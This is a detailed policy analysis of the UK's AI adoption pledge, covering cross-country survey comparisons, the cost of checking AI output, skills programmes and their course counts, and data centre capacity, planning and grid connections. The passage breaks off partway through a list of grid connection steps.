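Surveys that use the same questions in both countries suggest that the UK is behind the United States in AI adoption. The separate official figures give the opposite ranking. In December 2025 the official American figure was 18%, while the ONS figure for UK firms of all sizes was about 25%. A government could use those figures to claim that the UK had already overtaken the United States.

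### Where the UK ranks when the questions match

Two recent studies allow a fairer comparison. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks and a university to put parallel questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, five of them in the G7, and asked whether they used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in their jobs.

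| G7 member | Firms using any AI, November 2025 to January 2026 | Workers using generative AI, January to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 43% |
| UK | 71% | 36% |
| Germany | 65% | between 26% and 36% |
| France | not covered | between 26% and 36% |
| Italy | not covered | 26% |
| Canada | not covered | not covered |
| Japan | not covered | not covered |

The UK comes second in both columns, seven points behind the United States and ahead of every other member covered. The two columns use different methods but give the same order, which is decent evidence for the ranking, although neither method is perfect. The worker survey used online panels, which are not random samples, and it misses AI that people use without noticing, such as summaries in search results.

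Survey timing does not explain the American lead among firms. US executives answered in November and UK executives between November and January, while UK use was rising by about a percentage point a month. Surveying both on the same day would probably have widened the gap slightly. German executives answered in January, so a common date would not have helped Germany catch up with the UK either.

There is less evidence on how deeply firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how long they personally used AI in a typical week, and the averages were 1.7 hours in the United States and 1.4 in both the UK and Germany. The UK is again behind the United States, but executives' own use is only a rough guide to how much their employees use AI.

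Bick and colleagues also looked at why Europe trails the United States. Differences in workers' jobs and backgrounds, and in firms' industry and size, accounted for 55% of the average gap. When the researchers also included whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, the factors together accounted for nearly all of it. This is a correlation, and keen workers may well prompt their employers to encourage AI use. Still, it suggests that catching up depends at least partly on managers, whom ministers can influence only indirectly.

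Bick and colleagues mention work by Liu and Wang that compares countries' AI use in 2024 through visits to AI sites and Google searches. Such data can cover places that no survey reaches. But surveys suggest that only about half of individuals' AI use is for work, so high traffic could reflect either business use or other uses, such as homework. Usage figures from AI companies have a similar problem, and each company's figures cover only its own customers.

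### How far the pledge can be tested

If "fastest" means the largest share of users, existing data are enough to show that the UK does not yet lead the G7, because it trails the United States by seven percentage points. The same data could not confirm a UK lead, since neither study covers Canada or Japan. To close the gap in three years, the UK's share would have to grow by over two points a year more than the American share. During that time, the UK could be adopting AI faster than the United States and still have a smaller share of users.

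The speed of AI adoption should become easier to compare across countries, because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. So far only the UK has an earlier round, so the survey has no American or German change to compare with the UK's rise from 61% to 71%. Bick and colleagues already have two rounds for five G7 members, the first from May and June 2025. With samples of this size, though, one country's rise would have to exceed another's by about three percentage points to rule out sampling error as a plausible explanation.

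Comparing the depth of AI adoption across the G7 would require other countries to ask questions similar to the ONS's new ones. The ONS is working with statisticians abroad and with the AI Economics Institute, and aims to settle its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027, a year after the lecture. Ministers could choose a survey, a starting figure and a deadline sooner than that.

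## Skills, training and the time spent checking AI's work

UK firms most often get stuck on finding a use for AI tools, which earn them nothing until they do. The government's biggest skills programme covers a later step, teaching individuals to use the tools. Thompson and Sawyer were right to call for skills and training in March, but a haulage firm cannot learn from a short online course which of its jobs to change.

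### From buying a tool to gaining from it

An accountancy practice that buys chatbot licences for its staff still has to choose a task for the tool, such as drafting letters that ask clients for missing documents. The practice needs up-to-date client records that the tool can read. Staff must learn how to instruct the tool and where it tends to go wrong, and somebody has to check each letter before it goes out. Finishing the letters earlier does not itself make the practice money. The partners have to use the freed time, perhaps to take on more clients.

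Firms struggle most with deciding what to use AI for. In research that the UK government commissioned in early 2025, 71% of firms cited the lack of an identified use as a barrier and 60% cited limited skills, according to its June response to the AI Champions. Firms in techUK's poll complained more about upfront costs, but the two results are compatible, because almost any price looks high to a manager who cannot say what the tool would do.

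Businesses told the Champions that their data was often scattered or of poor quality, and that they were unsure how to manage it.

Estimates of the skills shortage vary with the question asked. The UK government's press release *Free AI training for all* (January 2026) reported that only 21% of UK workers felt confident using AI at work, and that the Federation of Small Businesses estimated 46% of small firms lacked the skills or knowledge to use it well. Lloyds found that 31% of businesses thought their workforce lacked the AI skills they needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lloyds to Fund 500 AI Skills Apprenticeships for Small UK Businesses* (2026).

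In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking. Far fewer have reorganised work. IT Brief UK reported that 86% of the AI-using small and medium-sized firms in the British Chambers of Commerce survey had left job roles unchanged.

### What the £29bn figure measures

Checking AI's work costs larger businesses £29bn a year, according to UnlikelyAI research that City AM cited in March. Censuswide surveyed 1,000 organisational decision-makers for the research, in the public sector, healthcare, insurance, finance, energy and other utilities. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* reproduces UnlikelyAI's account of the results. Respondents estimated that employees in their organisation spent an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI, and 2 hours 30 minutes checking, verifying or redoing its output.

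The figure is managers' estimate of how long employees spend checking AI's work, and few managers are likely to have timed it. City AM described it as the time employees actually spend.

UnlikelyAI calculated the £29bn by multiplying the checking time by the number of people working for UK organisations with 250 or more employees, and by their wages. Its announcement doesn't give the headcount or the hourly wage. Two and a half hours a week is 130 hours a year, so 11 million workers on a little over £20 an hour would produce the total. The arithmetic is plausible, but it assumes that staff at supermarkets and building firms spend as much time checking AI as staff at banks and hospitals.

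The bigger problem is that UnlikelyAI presents the whole £29bn as lost productivity. Checking is part of the cost of producing work with AI. Whether a firm loses productivity depends on how long the same work would have taken without AI, which UnlikelyAI's estimate doesn't take into account. Using and checking AI took 5 hours 11 minutes a week in total. If employees would have needed eight hours to do that work by hand, AI saved them 2 hours 49 minutes, but if they would have needed five, it added 11 minutes.

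UnlikelyAI also has a product to sell. It combines the neural networks behind chatbots with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit logical rules. The company's founder, William Tunstall-Pedoe, says the resulting models are fully accurate and can explain every decision, a claim that appeals more to firms the more time they lose checking ordinary chatbots. Some of his advice is sensible regardless of his commercial interest, such as agreeing within each team when AI is appropriate.

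The survey suggests that unreliable output is a nuisance. 31% of respondents said they saw factual or logical errors, 28% reported fabricated output, and only 57% saw any return on their organisation's AI investment. But 87% said they trusted AI's output at work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mistrust is the main problem.

Respondents mostly used ChatGPT, followed by Gemini, Claude, models built on Meta's LLaMA, and DeepSeek. Each name covers several versions that differ a good deal in accuracy, and developers replace them within months. Readers can therefore infer little from a result published in March 2026 about how much checking the models of December 2026 need.

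### How accuracy changes the time saved

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With AI, an employee spends 10 minutes instructing the tool and 20 minutes checking the draft. If the draft has a fault, the employee spends another 40 minutes repairing it. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any task:

Time saved = 60 − 10 − 20 − (share of drafts with a fault × 40)

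| Drafts with a fault | Average repair time | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 minutes | none |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 25% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 4 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 0% | none | 30 minutes |

Better accuracy helps a lot at first. Cutting the share of faulty drafts from 50% to 10% saves another 16 minutes per report, but eliminating the rest saves only four more. The employee still spends 20 minutes checking each report, so the firm then gains mainly by checking less.

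Whether a firm should stop checking AI drafts depends on how long a missed mistake would take to put right. When 10% of drafts have a fault, checking and repairs take an average of 24 minutes per report. Skipping them would save time only if a faulty report that went out took less than four hours to put right. When 1% have a fault, the limit rises to 34 hours. So as tools improve, a firm can reasonably stop checking routine emails long before it stops checking contracts. To make that choice sensibly, it has to keep a record of its own fault rate.

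Some work is much quicker to check than other work. A programmer can run a test to see whether code works, while a lawyer may have to read every source behind a memo. The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told a UK Parliament committee that AI had affected jobs only in pockets such as translation and coding, where the tasks are mostly verifiable. He said most other work still needs people who can verify the output.

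Some firms are trying to reduce this checking by having one AI check another's work. Woollacott (2026) reported the practice among some business leaders in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, and the headline calls it "an accident waiting to happen". It could sharply cut the 20 minutes of checking. But two models may well make the same mistake, so a firm would want evidence that the second model catches the important errors before moving staff to other work.

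### What other surveys found

The Work AI Institute's *The Work AI Index 2026* (2026), published by the workplace software company Glean, reports larger numbers. UK digital workers who use AI say it saves them 12 hours a week, but workers spend 6.3 hours a week giving it background information, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. If the 12 hours do not already account for that work, the net saving is 5.7 hours. Even that would be most of a working day, yet only 18% say their organisation is performing significantly better.

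The government's 2025 survey points to a similar gap. Technopolis Group reported that 75% of businesses using AI saw better workforce productivity, but 77% had not yet seen a measurable rise in revenue. Davis et al. used the same four-country survey of executives as Yotzov and colleagues and found that 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

The 75% and the 89% measure different things, so both can be true. The government's figure covers only AI users and reflects what they regard as improvement. Davis et al. included firms that do not use AI and defined productivity as sales per employee. A sales team that writes its emails in half the time is more productive in the everyday sense, but its sales per employee stay the same until it sells more or employs fewer people.

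Responses to the government's survey reflect the AI tools of 2025, and the executives were looking back over a period when most tools were even weaker. Both surveys therefore probably understate what current models can do. They may understate the benefit to firms by less, because firms still have to choose tasks for a better model and reorganise jobs around it.

These surveys all rely on what people say about their own work or their firm's. A field experiment would give stronger evidence. An employer could give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of a team, record how long each half took, including checking, and have someone grade the work without knowing who had used AI. This would show whether employees who feel faster really are, and whether any who are faster save time by doing worse work. The results would still apply only to the model and tasks tested.

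### The aim to train ten million workers

The government's main answer to the skills shortage is AI Skills Boost, a programme of free online courses. Starmer announced it in June 2025 with a target of training 7.5 million workers. In January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million people in small and medium-sized firms.

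Some of the courses take under 20 minutes. They cover tasks such as drafting text and routine administration, and people who finish selected courses receive a virtual badge. Technology companies developed the courses, and Skills England, the government's skills agency, assessed the selected ones against a benchmark. Smith (2026), the agency's chair, says in *AI Skills Boost* that the benchmark sets out the skills people need to use simple AI tools confidently and responsibly at work.

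These basics are useful but modest. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), from the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, describes a larger shortage, that of the skills needed to adopt and scale AI in a way that transforms work. Learning to redesign an insurer's claims department, for example, takes longer than 20 minutes.

The UK government's headline figure is 1,001,147 AI courses completed by January 2026. Its *AI Skills Boost* (2026) explains how officials calculated this total. Eleven companies, including Amazon, Barclays, Google and Microsoft, reported every AI course they had delivered since June 2025, from introductions to machine learning engineering. They included courses taken by their own employees as well as by customers. The government has not published a breakdown by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

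The count is therefore a weak measure of progress towards 10 million trained workers:

- Someone who takes three courses counts three times.
- An Accenture consultant on an advanced course counts the same as a café owner on a beginner's one.
- Many of the courses would probably have happened anyway. Microsoft said in January that it had already trained more than 1.5 million people in the UK in AI.

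Course completions do not show whether learners can spot a fabricated figure in a real report, or whether their employers have given them AI tools to use.

Ministers have had trouble with this kind of figure before. In *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, Patel (2026) described the "skills toolkit" website that the Department for Education launched during the pandemic. Its published figures included web hits as registrations and some three-minute views as completed courses. Nothing suggests that the new programme does the same, but outsiders cannot check this without a breakdown. Patel also found that about 60% of the courses on the AI Skills Hub, the programme's website, charge a fee, though nearly all those from Microsoft, Google and Amazon are free.

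### How many people have taken part

The number of courses has risen quickly, passing 1.7 million by April 2026, but the number of people who have taken them is harder to establish. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in May how many individuals had taken courses through the hub, the minister gave the number of registered learners instead.

| Date | Registered on the AI Skills Hub |
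|---|---|
| First seven months | over 2,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | 55,952 |
| 24 April 2026 | 65,965 |

The earliest figure comes from PwC UK, which designed the hub, and the March figure from Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Registrations rose sharply after the January relaunch. But 1.7 million courses would average about 26 per registered learner, so most people must have taken them through the companies' own platforms.

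Between January and April the programme added roughly 230,000 courses a month. At that rate the total would pass 14 million by the end of 2030, but it would meet the target of 10 million people only if the average learner took fewer than one and a half courses. Publishing the number of different people trained would show whether the programme was meeting the target, though the companies would need a way to avoid counting the same person twice.

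The difference between counting courses and counting people also affects the programme's value. The government estimates that training 10 million workers could add over £7.5bn a year to output, though it calls this estimate highly uncertain. It assumes that each trained worker produces 1% more, worth about £770. If 10 million courses turned out to mean 5 million people, the estimate would halve.

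On the other hand, the programme is cheap. The hub's contract has received £4m, about £60 for each learner registered by April, and that money pays for research and business support as well as the website. Even a small benefit per learner could justify the cost.

### Money for jobs, skills and trials

The £27m that Reeves mentioned in March is for TechLocal, a four-year scheme to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs. It also pays for new AI degrees and graduate traineeships. That should help firms that want to hire specialists, but most small firms will never employ one.

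The £200m package of June 2026 is closer to what the business groups had asked for. It is a collection of schemes for skills, local communities and industry rather than one fund, and its boundaries are unclear. The government's June response lists these sums:

- £200m for TechFirst, which trains young people for technology careers and includes AI and technology training for 400,000 pupils in disadvantaged schools.
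- £100m in grants through the BridgeAI programme, for businesses to test advanced British AI tools in live use.
- £20m for an Early Careers Jobs Alliance, in which employers, unions and training providers will rethink entry-level jobs.
- £4m for AI scholars to take up placements in start-ups or learn to found their own.

These add up to £324m, so some of the money probably lies outside the package. TechFirst was already worth £187m in January, so little of its £200m can have been new. Each AI Growth Zone also gets £5m to help local firms adopt AI and train workers, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

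The BridgeAI grants look the most useful for adoption because they let a business test whether a tool works in its own operations before paying the full cost. This addresses both the lack of a use for AI and uncertainty about the return.

A much smaller scheme in Barnsley takes a similar approach to training. In November the government awarded over £800,000 to four projects there, described in the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). One will train 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms to prepare quotes, tenders and safety paperwork using AI set up around each firm's own documents. Another will help 20 small businesses adopt AI. Both start from work the firm already does, so trainees don't have to guess where AI might fit. The projects are too new to have shown results, and this sort of training will be hard to provide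 for 10 million people.

Larger employers are filling part of the gap. Lloyds plans to fund 500 AI apprenticeships at small firms over two years, using money from the training levy that large employers pay. CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) describes a telecoms company that put a thousand employees through AI apprenticeships in six months and opened its levy funding to smaller firms. Apprenticeships will reach far fewer people than badges because they require a much bigger commitment.

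### What the AI Champions asked for

The AI Champions, business figures appointed by the government, published six adoption plans in June. *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (UK government, 2026) summarises them, and the government's June response adds some detail.

| Industry | Main obstacles | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Trials that never become regular use | Shared funding to find, test and expand uses; showcase factories |
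| Clean energy (interim) | Data gaps, unclear governance, limited skills | Recommendations to follow a review |
| Creative industries | Skills, confidence, worries about intellectual property | Courses for workers and leaders |
| Digital and technologies | Building AI into everyday work | A library of proven uses; the jobs alliance |
| Life sciences | Access to health data and compute, lack of training | Pooled research data; secure access to NHS data |
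| Professional and business services | Staff adopting AI faster than managers change the firm | Regulatory changes for ministers to consider |

A seventh plan, for financial services, came later. In *AI Adoption Plan*, Rees and Dhawan set out next steps for the government, regulators and industry. Reeves had left the plan out of her Mansion House speech, but it appeared before Starmer's government ended.

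The plans mainly call for the government to share the cost of trying AI out, provide access to public data and computing power, and make the rules clearer. Much of the remaining work falls to industry. For example, techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* says the trade association has agreed to work on the library of uses. That is a cheap and sensible response to the barrier firms cite most, though an example from a software company may not help a care home much.

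The government welcomed the plans but did not adopt them. It called them independent and "not formally part of government strategy", said it expected the £200m package to support the leading proposals, and promised to meet the Champions every quarter. It attached a specific sum to only one proposal, the jobs alliance. The Cabinet Office updated *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) on 16 November, but only to correct figures in the creative industries plan.

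### Whether management is the main obstacle

In November 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce published *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*, a collection of 29 essays by people in business, politics and universities. The contributors write for themselves, but according to the introduction they share the view that adopting AI successfully takes leadership, organisational change, skills, investment and trust as well as the technology. Kirstine Dale, chief AI officer at the Met Office, called her essay *The real AI challenge is not technology. It is change*. Jason Mashinchi, who runs the company Cambridge Kinetics, called adoption "an operations problem, not a technology problem".

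Catherine Wilks of the accountancy firm BDO asked why enthusiasm for AI has not always produced financial returns. She wants firms to judge AI projects against their business objectives rather than by how many experiments they run. The same test would improve the skills programme, which reports how many courses people finish.

Many of the contributors have a commercial interest in this argument. Google, Microsoft, Intuit and Xero all sell software with AI in it, and it suits them to blame the customer's organisation when the software brings no return. Dale's view is more persuasive because the Met Office is a user of AI.

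Other evidence mostly supports the contributors. Managers are responsible for finding uses for AI and for changing employees' roles once a tool works. The government cites ONS data suggesting that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI. Good management may not fully explain the difference, because well-run firms also tend to be larger and more productive, and Yotzov and colleagues linked both traits to greater use of AI.

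The technology also matters. In the worked example, a tool that got half its drafts wrong saved 10 minutes an hour, and no reorganisation would have made it a good tool. As models become more accurate, poor tools become a weaker excuse, and more of the remaining gain depends on what managers check and what they ask staff to do with the time saved. This is a problem for a policy built around training individual workers, because an employee with a training badge can draft a letter faster but usually cannot decide that the firm should stop sending it.

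## Data centres and supercomputers planned and built

The UK has about 2 GW of data centre capacity. The government estimates that the country will need 6 GW by 2030, but developers have started building only a small part of the difference, so the government looks likely to fall well short of its plans. British firms could still adopt AI quickly, because the AI they use does not have to run in the UK. The chatbot that an accountancy practice uses to draft letters, for example, may well run abroad.

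### What data centres and supercomputers supply

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of computers. Some organisations run their own, while others rent space in a shared one. The big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build the largest sites and sell computing over the internet. The industry measures a data centre by the power it can draw, which limits how many machines it can run.

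AI companies use data centres to train models on large amounts of data and to run the finished models each time someone uses them, which is called inference. A firm that adopts AI is nearly always buying inference. In an evidence paper on compute, DSIT (2025), then the government's science department, cited estimates that inference would make up 57% to 71% of UK demand by 2035, up from 16% in 2023.

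Public supercomputers serve a much smaller group. The AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, gives computing time to researchers, public bodies and some companies. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised over £1bn to make it 20 times more powerful by 2030. It also guaranteed access for the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. The roadmap promised up to £750m more for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, which will run scientific simulations and AI.

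Researchers run short of computing power. According to DSIT, the team at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital that built a model to diagnose eye disease had to shrink its scans from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, partly because it lacked compute. This discarded more than 98% of the pixels. But Isambard-AI and Dawn together supply less than 0.01 GW, so even 20 times as much would barely affect the national total. A university can use them to develop a diagnostic tool, but a chain of opticians would run that tool on commercial machines.

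### What the 6 GW estimate covers

The estimate comes from the roadmap, in which DSIT forecast a need for at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity by 2030, three times all the capacity the UK then had. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) later described the 6 GW as AI data centre capacity, while the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) described it as the need for data centre capacity in general. The UK has about 4 GW left to build if ordinary data centres count, and considerably more if only AI data centres do.

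The modelling, which the consultancy McKinsey produced for DSIT, supports the Commons Library's version. Its middle scenario puts demand at 6.3 GW in 2030 for AI and traditional computing combined. Traditional computing, such as databases and websites, accounted for about two thirds of the 1.8 GW demand in 2024. It would need about 1.7 GW in 2030 at the 6% annual growth DSIT expected, which leaves roughly 4.6 GW for AI. The 6 GW is therefore best understood as the need for all data centres, and the Covenant's wording probably overstates the AI share by more than 1 GW.

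The estimate is also very uncertain. McKinsey's scenarios for demand in 2030 range from 5.1 GW to 8.5 GW, and DSIT called the analysis preliminary. DSIT warned that the UK could be short by as much as 5 GW, but that figure combines the highest demand with the 3.3 GW of supply expected if the government did nothing. In the middle scenarios, which assume that developers no longer face long delays in connecting to the grid, supply reaches 5.3 GW and the shortfall is 1 GW.

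### How a project gets built

After finding a site, a developer needs planning consent, a power supply, finance and a tenant before construction makes sense. The order varies, and each step can hold up the others. Lenders want a tenant who will pay rent for years, and tenants want to know when the power will arrive. In October, Microsoft dropped out as the main tenant of a planned data centre in Essex after delays in securing power, as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* and Koopman reported.

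DataVita's project in Lanarkshire already has most of this in place. In August 2026 DataVita secured £300m from five lenders to expand one data centre and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202m of it. DataVita's managing director said that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt.

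Most projects are nowhere near this stage. The day after the October Budget, Science Works published an analysis which found that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction and that more than two fifths had no announced tenant. The 13% represents very different amounts of capacity depending on which projects count as planned, and estimates of the total differ nearly fourfold:

| Estimate of planned capacity | Total | 13% of the total |
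|---|---|---|
| Projects by established data centre operators, October 2026 | 5.3 GW | 0.7 GW |
| Planning data, April 2026 | 8.1 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Planning data, September 2026 | over 14 GW | over 1.8 GW |
| All planned or announced projects, October 2026 | nearly 20 GW | nearly 2.6 GW |

Alexander (2026) compiled the October totals in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* from trade directories, industry databases, government data and company websites. The planning figures come from Barbour ABI, which tracks construction projects. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used Barbour ABI's data in April and estimated many sites' capacity from their floor area, because planning applications don't have to identify a building as a data centre. ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026) reported the September figure.

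Even the largest amount in the right-hand column, added to the existing 2 GW, would leave the UK about 1.4 GW short of 6 GW. The shortfall may be larger. Specification Online's *UK data centre take-up continues to concentrate on London* (2026) reported that the property company Savills counted only 242 MW (about 0.24 GW) under construction early in 2026. The counts may differ because some include a whole campus once work starts on its first building.

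The pace of completion is also discouraging. Developers delivered a record 231 MW in 2025. Savills' figures for 2026 add up to about 114 MW, roughly half the 2025 total, if everything finishes on time. To reach 6 GW by the end of 2030, the UK would have to add about 1 GW a year from 2027, more than four times the record.

The rapid growth in planned capacity does little to answer this, because applying for planning permission costs far less than building a data centre. Only about a quarter of the capacity in Alexander's full list comes from companies that already operate data centres. Much of the rest comes from property developers and infrastructure companies, some of which still need to find a buyer or tenant. Computer Weekly generously assumed that every project with planning consent would finish on schedule, and still reached only 4.9 GW by 2030, including existing sites. More consents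 could close the gap in planned capacity, but a build typically takes three years, so construction would have to start in 2027 to finish by 2030.

### Progress in the five AI Growth Zones

When City AM reviewed the AI Growth Zones in January 2026, one of the four had begun preparing the ground. Lanarkshire has since joined Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales and South Wales, bringing the total to five. DSIT wanted each zone to be able to supply at least 500 MW by 2030, and at least one to exceed 1 GW. If the zones only met those minimums, they would add 3 GW, and the UK would need another 1 GW from elsewhere.

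The evidence on progress is best for Lanarkshire and the North East. In Lanarkshire, DataVita has finance and customers and is building. But £300m is less than 4% of the £8bn-plus of private investment the Scottish government expects there. The only tenant announced for the zone's huge new data centre is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing. Alexander argues that CoreWeave would be very vulnerable if investors lost confidence in AI. DataVita may have other customers it has not named, but depending on one large tenant is a risk for a scheme of this size.

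There are also doubts about power. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reported a Guardian investigation which found that a large Scottish development had misrepresented its plans for supplying the site with a nuclear reactor's worth of power. Based on the £8.2bn figure, this is probably the Lanarkshire scheme.

In the North East, the growth zone seems to have added less than its launch implied. The government said in September 2025 that the zone could attract up to £20bn. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that a later freedom of information request showed the £20bn was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and nobody had committed it. Ten large data centres in the region had planning permission six months before the zone existed, and developers planned no others. The zone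 could still speed these projects up through faster connections and cheaper power, but ministers can hardly credit their policy with the whole development.

Vantage's campus near Cardiff is the only operating UK data centre above 100 MW in Alexander's data, but it predates the South Wales growth zone.

Totals for the whole programme warrant similar caution. Wired-Gov's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* carries a parliamentary research note from March that put planned investment across the five zones at £28.2bn and expected jobs at 15,000. Megawatts in operation would be a better measure of progress and harder to inflate.

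### Planning reform and local opposition

The government has made planning consent for data centres easier to get. Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for them. Developers can also ask the Secretary of State to decide instead of the council, through the system for nationally significant infrastructure. A draft policy published with the Budget sets a 100 MW threshold for this system and a presumption in favour of consent.

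This could change who decides on most new capacity. Data centres above 100 MW make up 7% of today's capacity in Alexander's data, but 73% (about 3.9 GW) of the capacity established operators plan. A single national decision should be quicker and more predictable than a series of local ones.

Planning consent does not seem to be the biggest constraint. In April, Computer Weekly counted about 3.3 GW of projects that had consent and were due by 2030, many times what Savills found under construction. Data Centre Review's *The UK’s data centre pipeline continues to soar* (2026) reported that the construction analysts Glenigan expected 29 approved projects to start this year. But a faster planning system does little for a developer that has permission but no power or tenant.

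Faster consent also risks more conflict with residents. In September, people in Bideford, Devon, protested against a proposed 850-acre AI data centre. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes such resistance as mounting. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns in Scotland, said in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) that the Covenant's voluntary tests would not protect the environment.

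Residents understandably complain about the balance of drawbacks and benefits. A £10bn campus at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 permanent jobs on site, according to Clark and colleagues, or one for every £25m. There will be more jobs during construction, and new business rates may help the council, but a town that expects a new industrial employer will be disappointed.

The public has had little say in AI Growth Zones. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that the government had held no national consultation on them. Ministers met only two community groups about data centres in the two years to June 2026, both after choosing their areas as zones, while 84% of their meetings with outside organisations were with businesses or trade associations. Spotlight on Corruption campaigns for a pause on new AI data centres, but these findings concern who met whom and don't depend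 on its view of the policy. Germany, Canada and Ireland all consulted the public on their national strategies. Consultation takes time, but skipping it can also cause delays if people who feel ignored bring a legal challenge.

The government does not intend to pause data centre construction. In November the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

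### Whether adoption depends on computers in Britain

UK firms can buy AI services that run in other countries, and many probably do so without knowing it. The government's November 2025 argument that the UK needs domestic AI data centres to fully realise AI's potential for economic growth is therefore mostly wrong when applied to the adoption pledge.

AI use among firms with ten or more employees nearly tripled between September 2023 and June 2026, according to the ONS. The UK ranked second among the G7 members in the surveys that allow a fair comparison, although DSIT considered its data centre sector poorly suited to AI. Developers added about 470 MW of UK data centre capacity from the start of 2024 to March 2026, an increase of roughly a third, but much of that was for cloud services that have little to do with AI.

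Distance matters for some uses. DSIT pointed out that delay-sensitive AI tasks, such as driverless cars and high-frequency trading, need a response within 15 to 200 milliseconds. But a signal can travel from London to the east coast of the United States and back in under 100 milliseconds, and to Ireland or the Netherlands much faster. A solicitor who waits several seconds for a chatbot to summarise a contract will not notice the difference. A driverless car can and must do its most urgent computing on board, because it has to brake even when it loses its signal.

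Some in the industry also worry that companies will train their models abroad. Lee Myall, who runs the fibre network company Neos Networks, warned in City AM's *UK's AI vision faces infrastructure reality check* that Britain could become "an inference-only nation". This might weaken British AI research, and Britain would lose some investment. It would do little harm to adoption, since firms adopting AI buy inference.

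A better economic argument for domestic data centres is that firms may soon need far more computing power, as those that now use a chatbot for emails start running AI agents for hours at a time. If the world ran short of computing power, prices would rise and British customers might have to wait behind larger ones. Domestic data centres would help only partly, because an American company that owns a site in Slough can sell its capacity to customers anywhere. To be sure of supply, the government or British firms would need contracts that reserve capacity.

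Demand for UK compute might also be weaker than the 6 GW estimate assumes. Will Stone, who contributed to the Science Works analysis, told Koopman that the missing tenants suggested weaker demand. Britain could use a lot of AI without needing many computers of its own, particularly when electricity is so much cheaper elsewhere. However, tenants sometimes sign in private, so a project with no announced tenant may still have one.

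The market for existing space suggests the opposite. Only 8% of UK data centre capacity was vacant at the start of 2026, down from 27% in 2016, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK Data Centre Vacancy Hits 8%* (2026). Savills told ITPro (*The UK is running on fumes*) that customers increasingly reserve space before it is finished. But 91% of that capacity is in London, where banks and cloud companies want to be close to their users. Demand there is little evidence that anyone wants 500 MW for AI in Northumberland. Alexander also concludes that much of today's capacity sits unused, which could be true even with few vacancies, because customers can rent space and leave part of it idle.

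National security is a stronger reason to build data centres in the UK than AI adoption is. In the Covenant, HM Treasury argued that the NHS, defence and other critical services cannot rely entirely on overseas infrastructure, and that domestic capacity would give the UK more options if compute became scarce. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs it to keep working during a diplomatic dispute or after damage to an undersea cable. Some health and defence data may also have to stay in the country.

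This argument justifies much less than 6 GW. DSIT expected the whole public sector to need about 0.2 GW in 2030, or 3% of total demand. Banks, energy networks and other essential private services would add to that, but non-essential uses, such as a furniture shop's marketing chatbot, would not. Witnesses told a UK Parliament committee that some computing can be done abroad while some has to stay in the UK for security and the NHS, and that the split was "really uncertain". The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* accepted that the UK need not build everything itself, although it favours a large expansion.

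Location is also only part of the security question. Large American companies dominate the projects under construction, and DSIT acknowledged that foreign organisations might still gain access to sensitive information held in UK data centres. Data centres are also concentrated in London, so a regional power failure could affect many sites at once. A government worried mainly about hospitals and defence could do more by reserving a few hundred megawatts across several regions, under firm British control, than by counting every data centre towards the 6 GW target.

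## Electricity prices and waits for a grid connection

Some new data centres in Britain cannot get enough grid power until the 2030s, and industrial electricity costs about four times as much as in the United States. In 2026 the government and Ofgem, the energy regulator, worked mostly on shortening the wait. Their proposals should remove many projects from the queue that nobody intends to build. They do much less about the price, a problem data centres share with the shops and factories that would have to adopt AI.

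### How a data centre gets connected

Great Britain has a high-voltage transmission network, which moves electricity around the country, and local distribution networks, which deliver it to most buildings. Network companies own the wires. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, plans the system and manages the queue for connections to the transmission network. Ofgem regulates NESO and the network companies, and decides on major changes to the connection rules.

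A large data centre goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer secures rights to a site and usually starts seeking planning permission.
2. It applies to NESO for a transmission connection, or to the local network company for a distribution connection.
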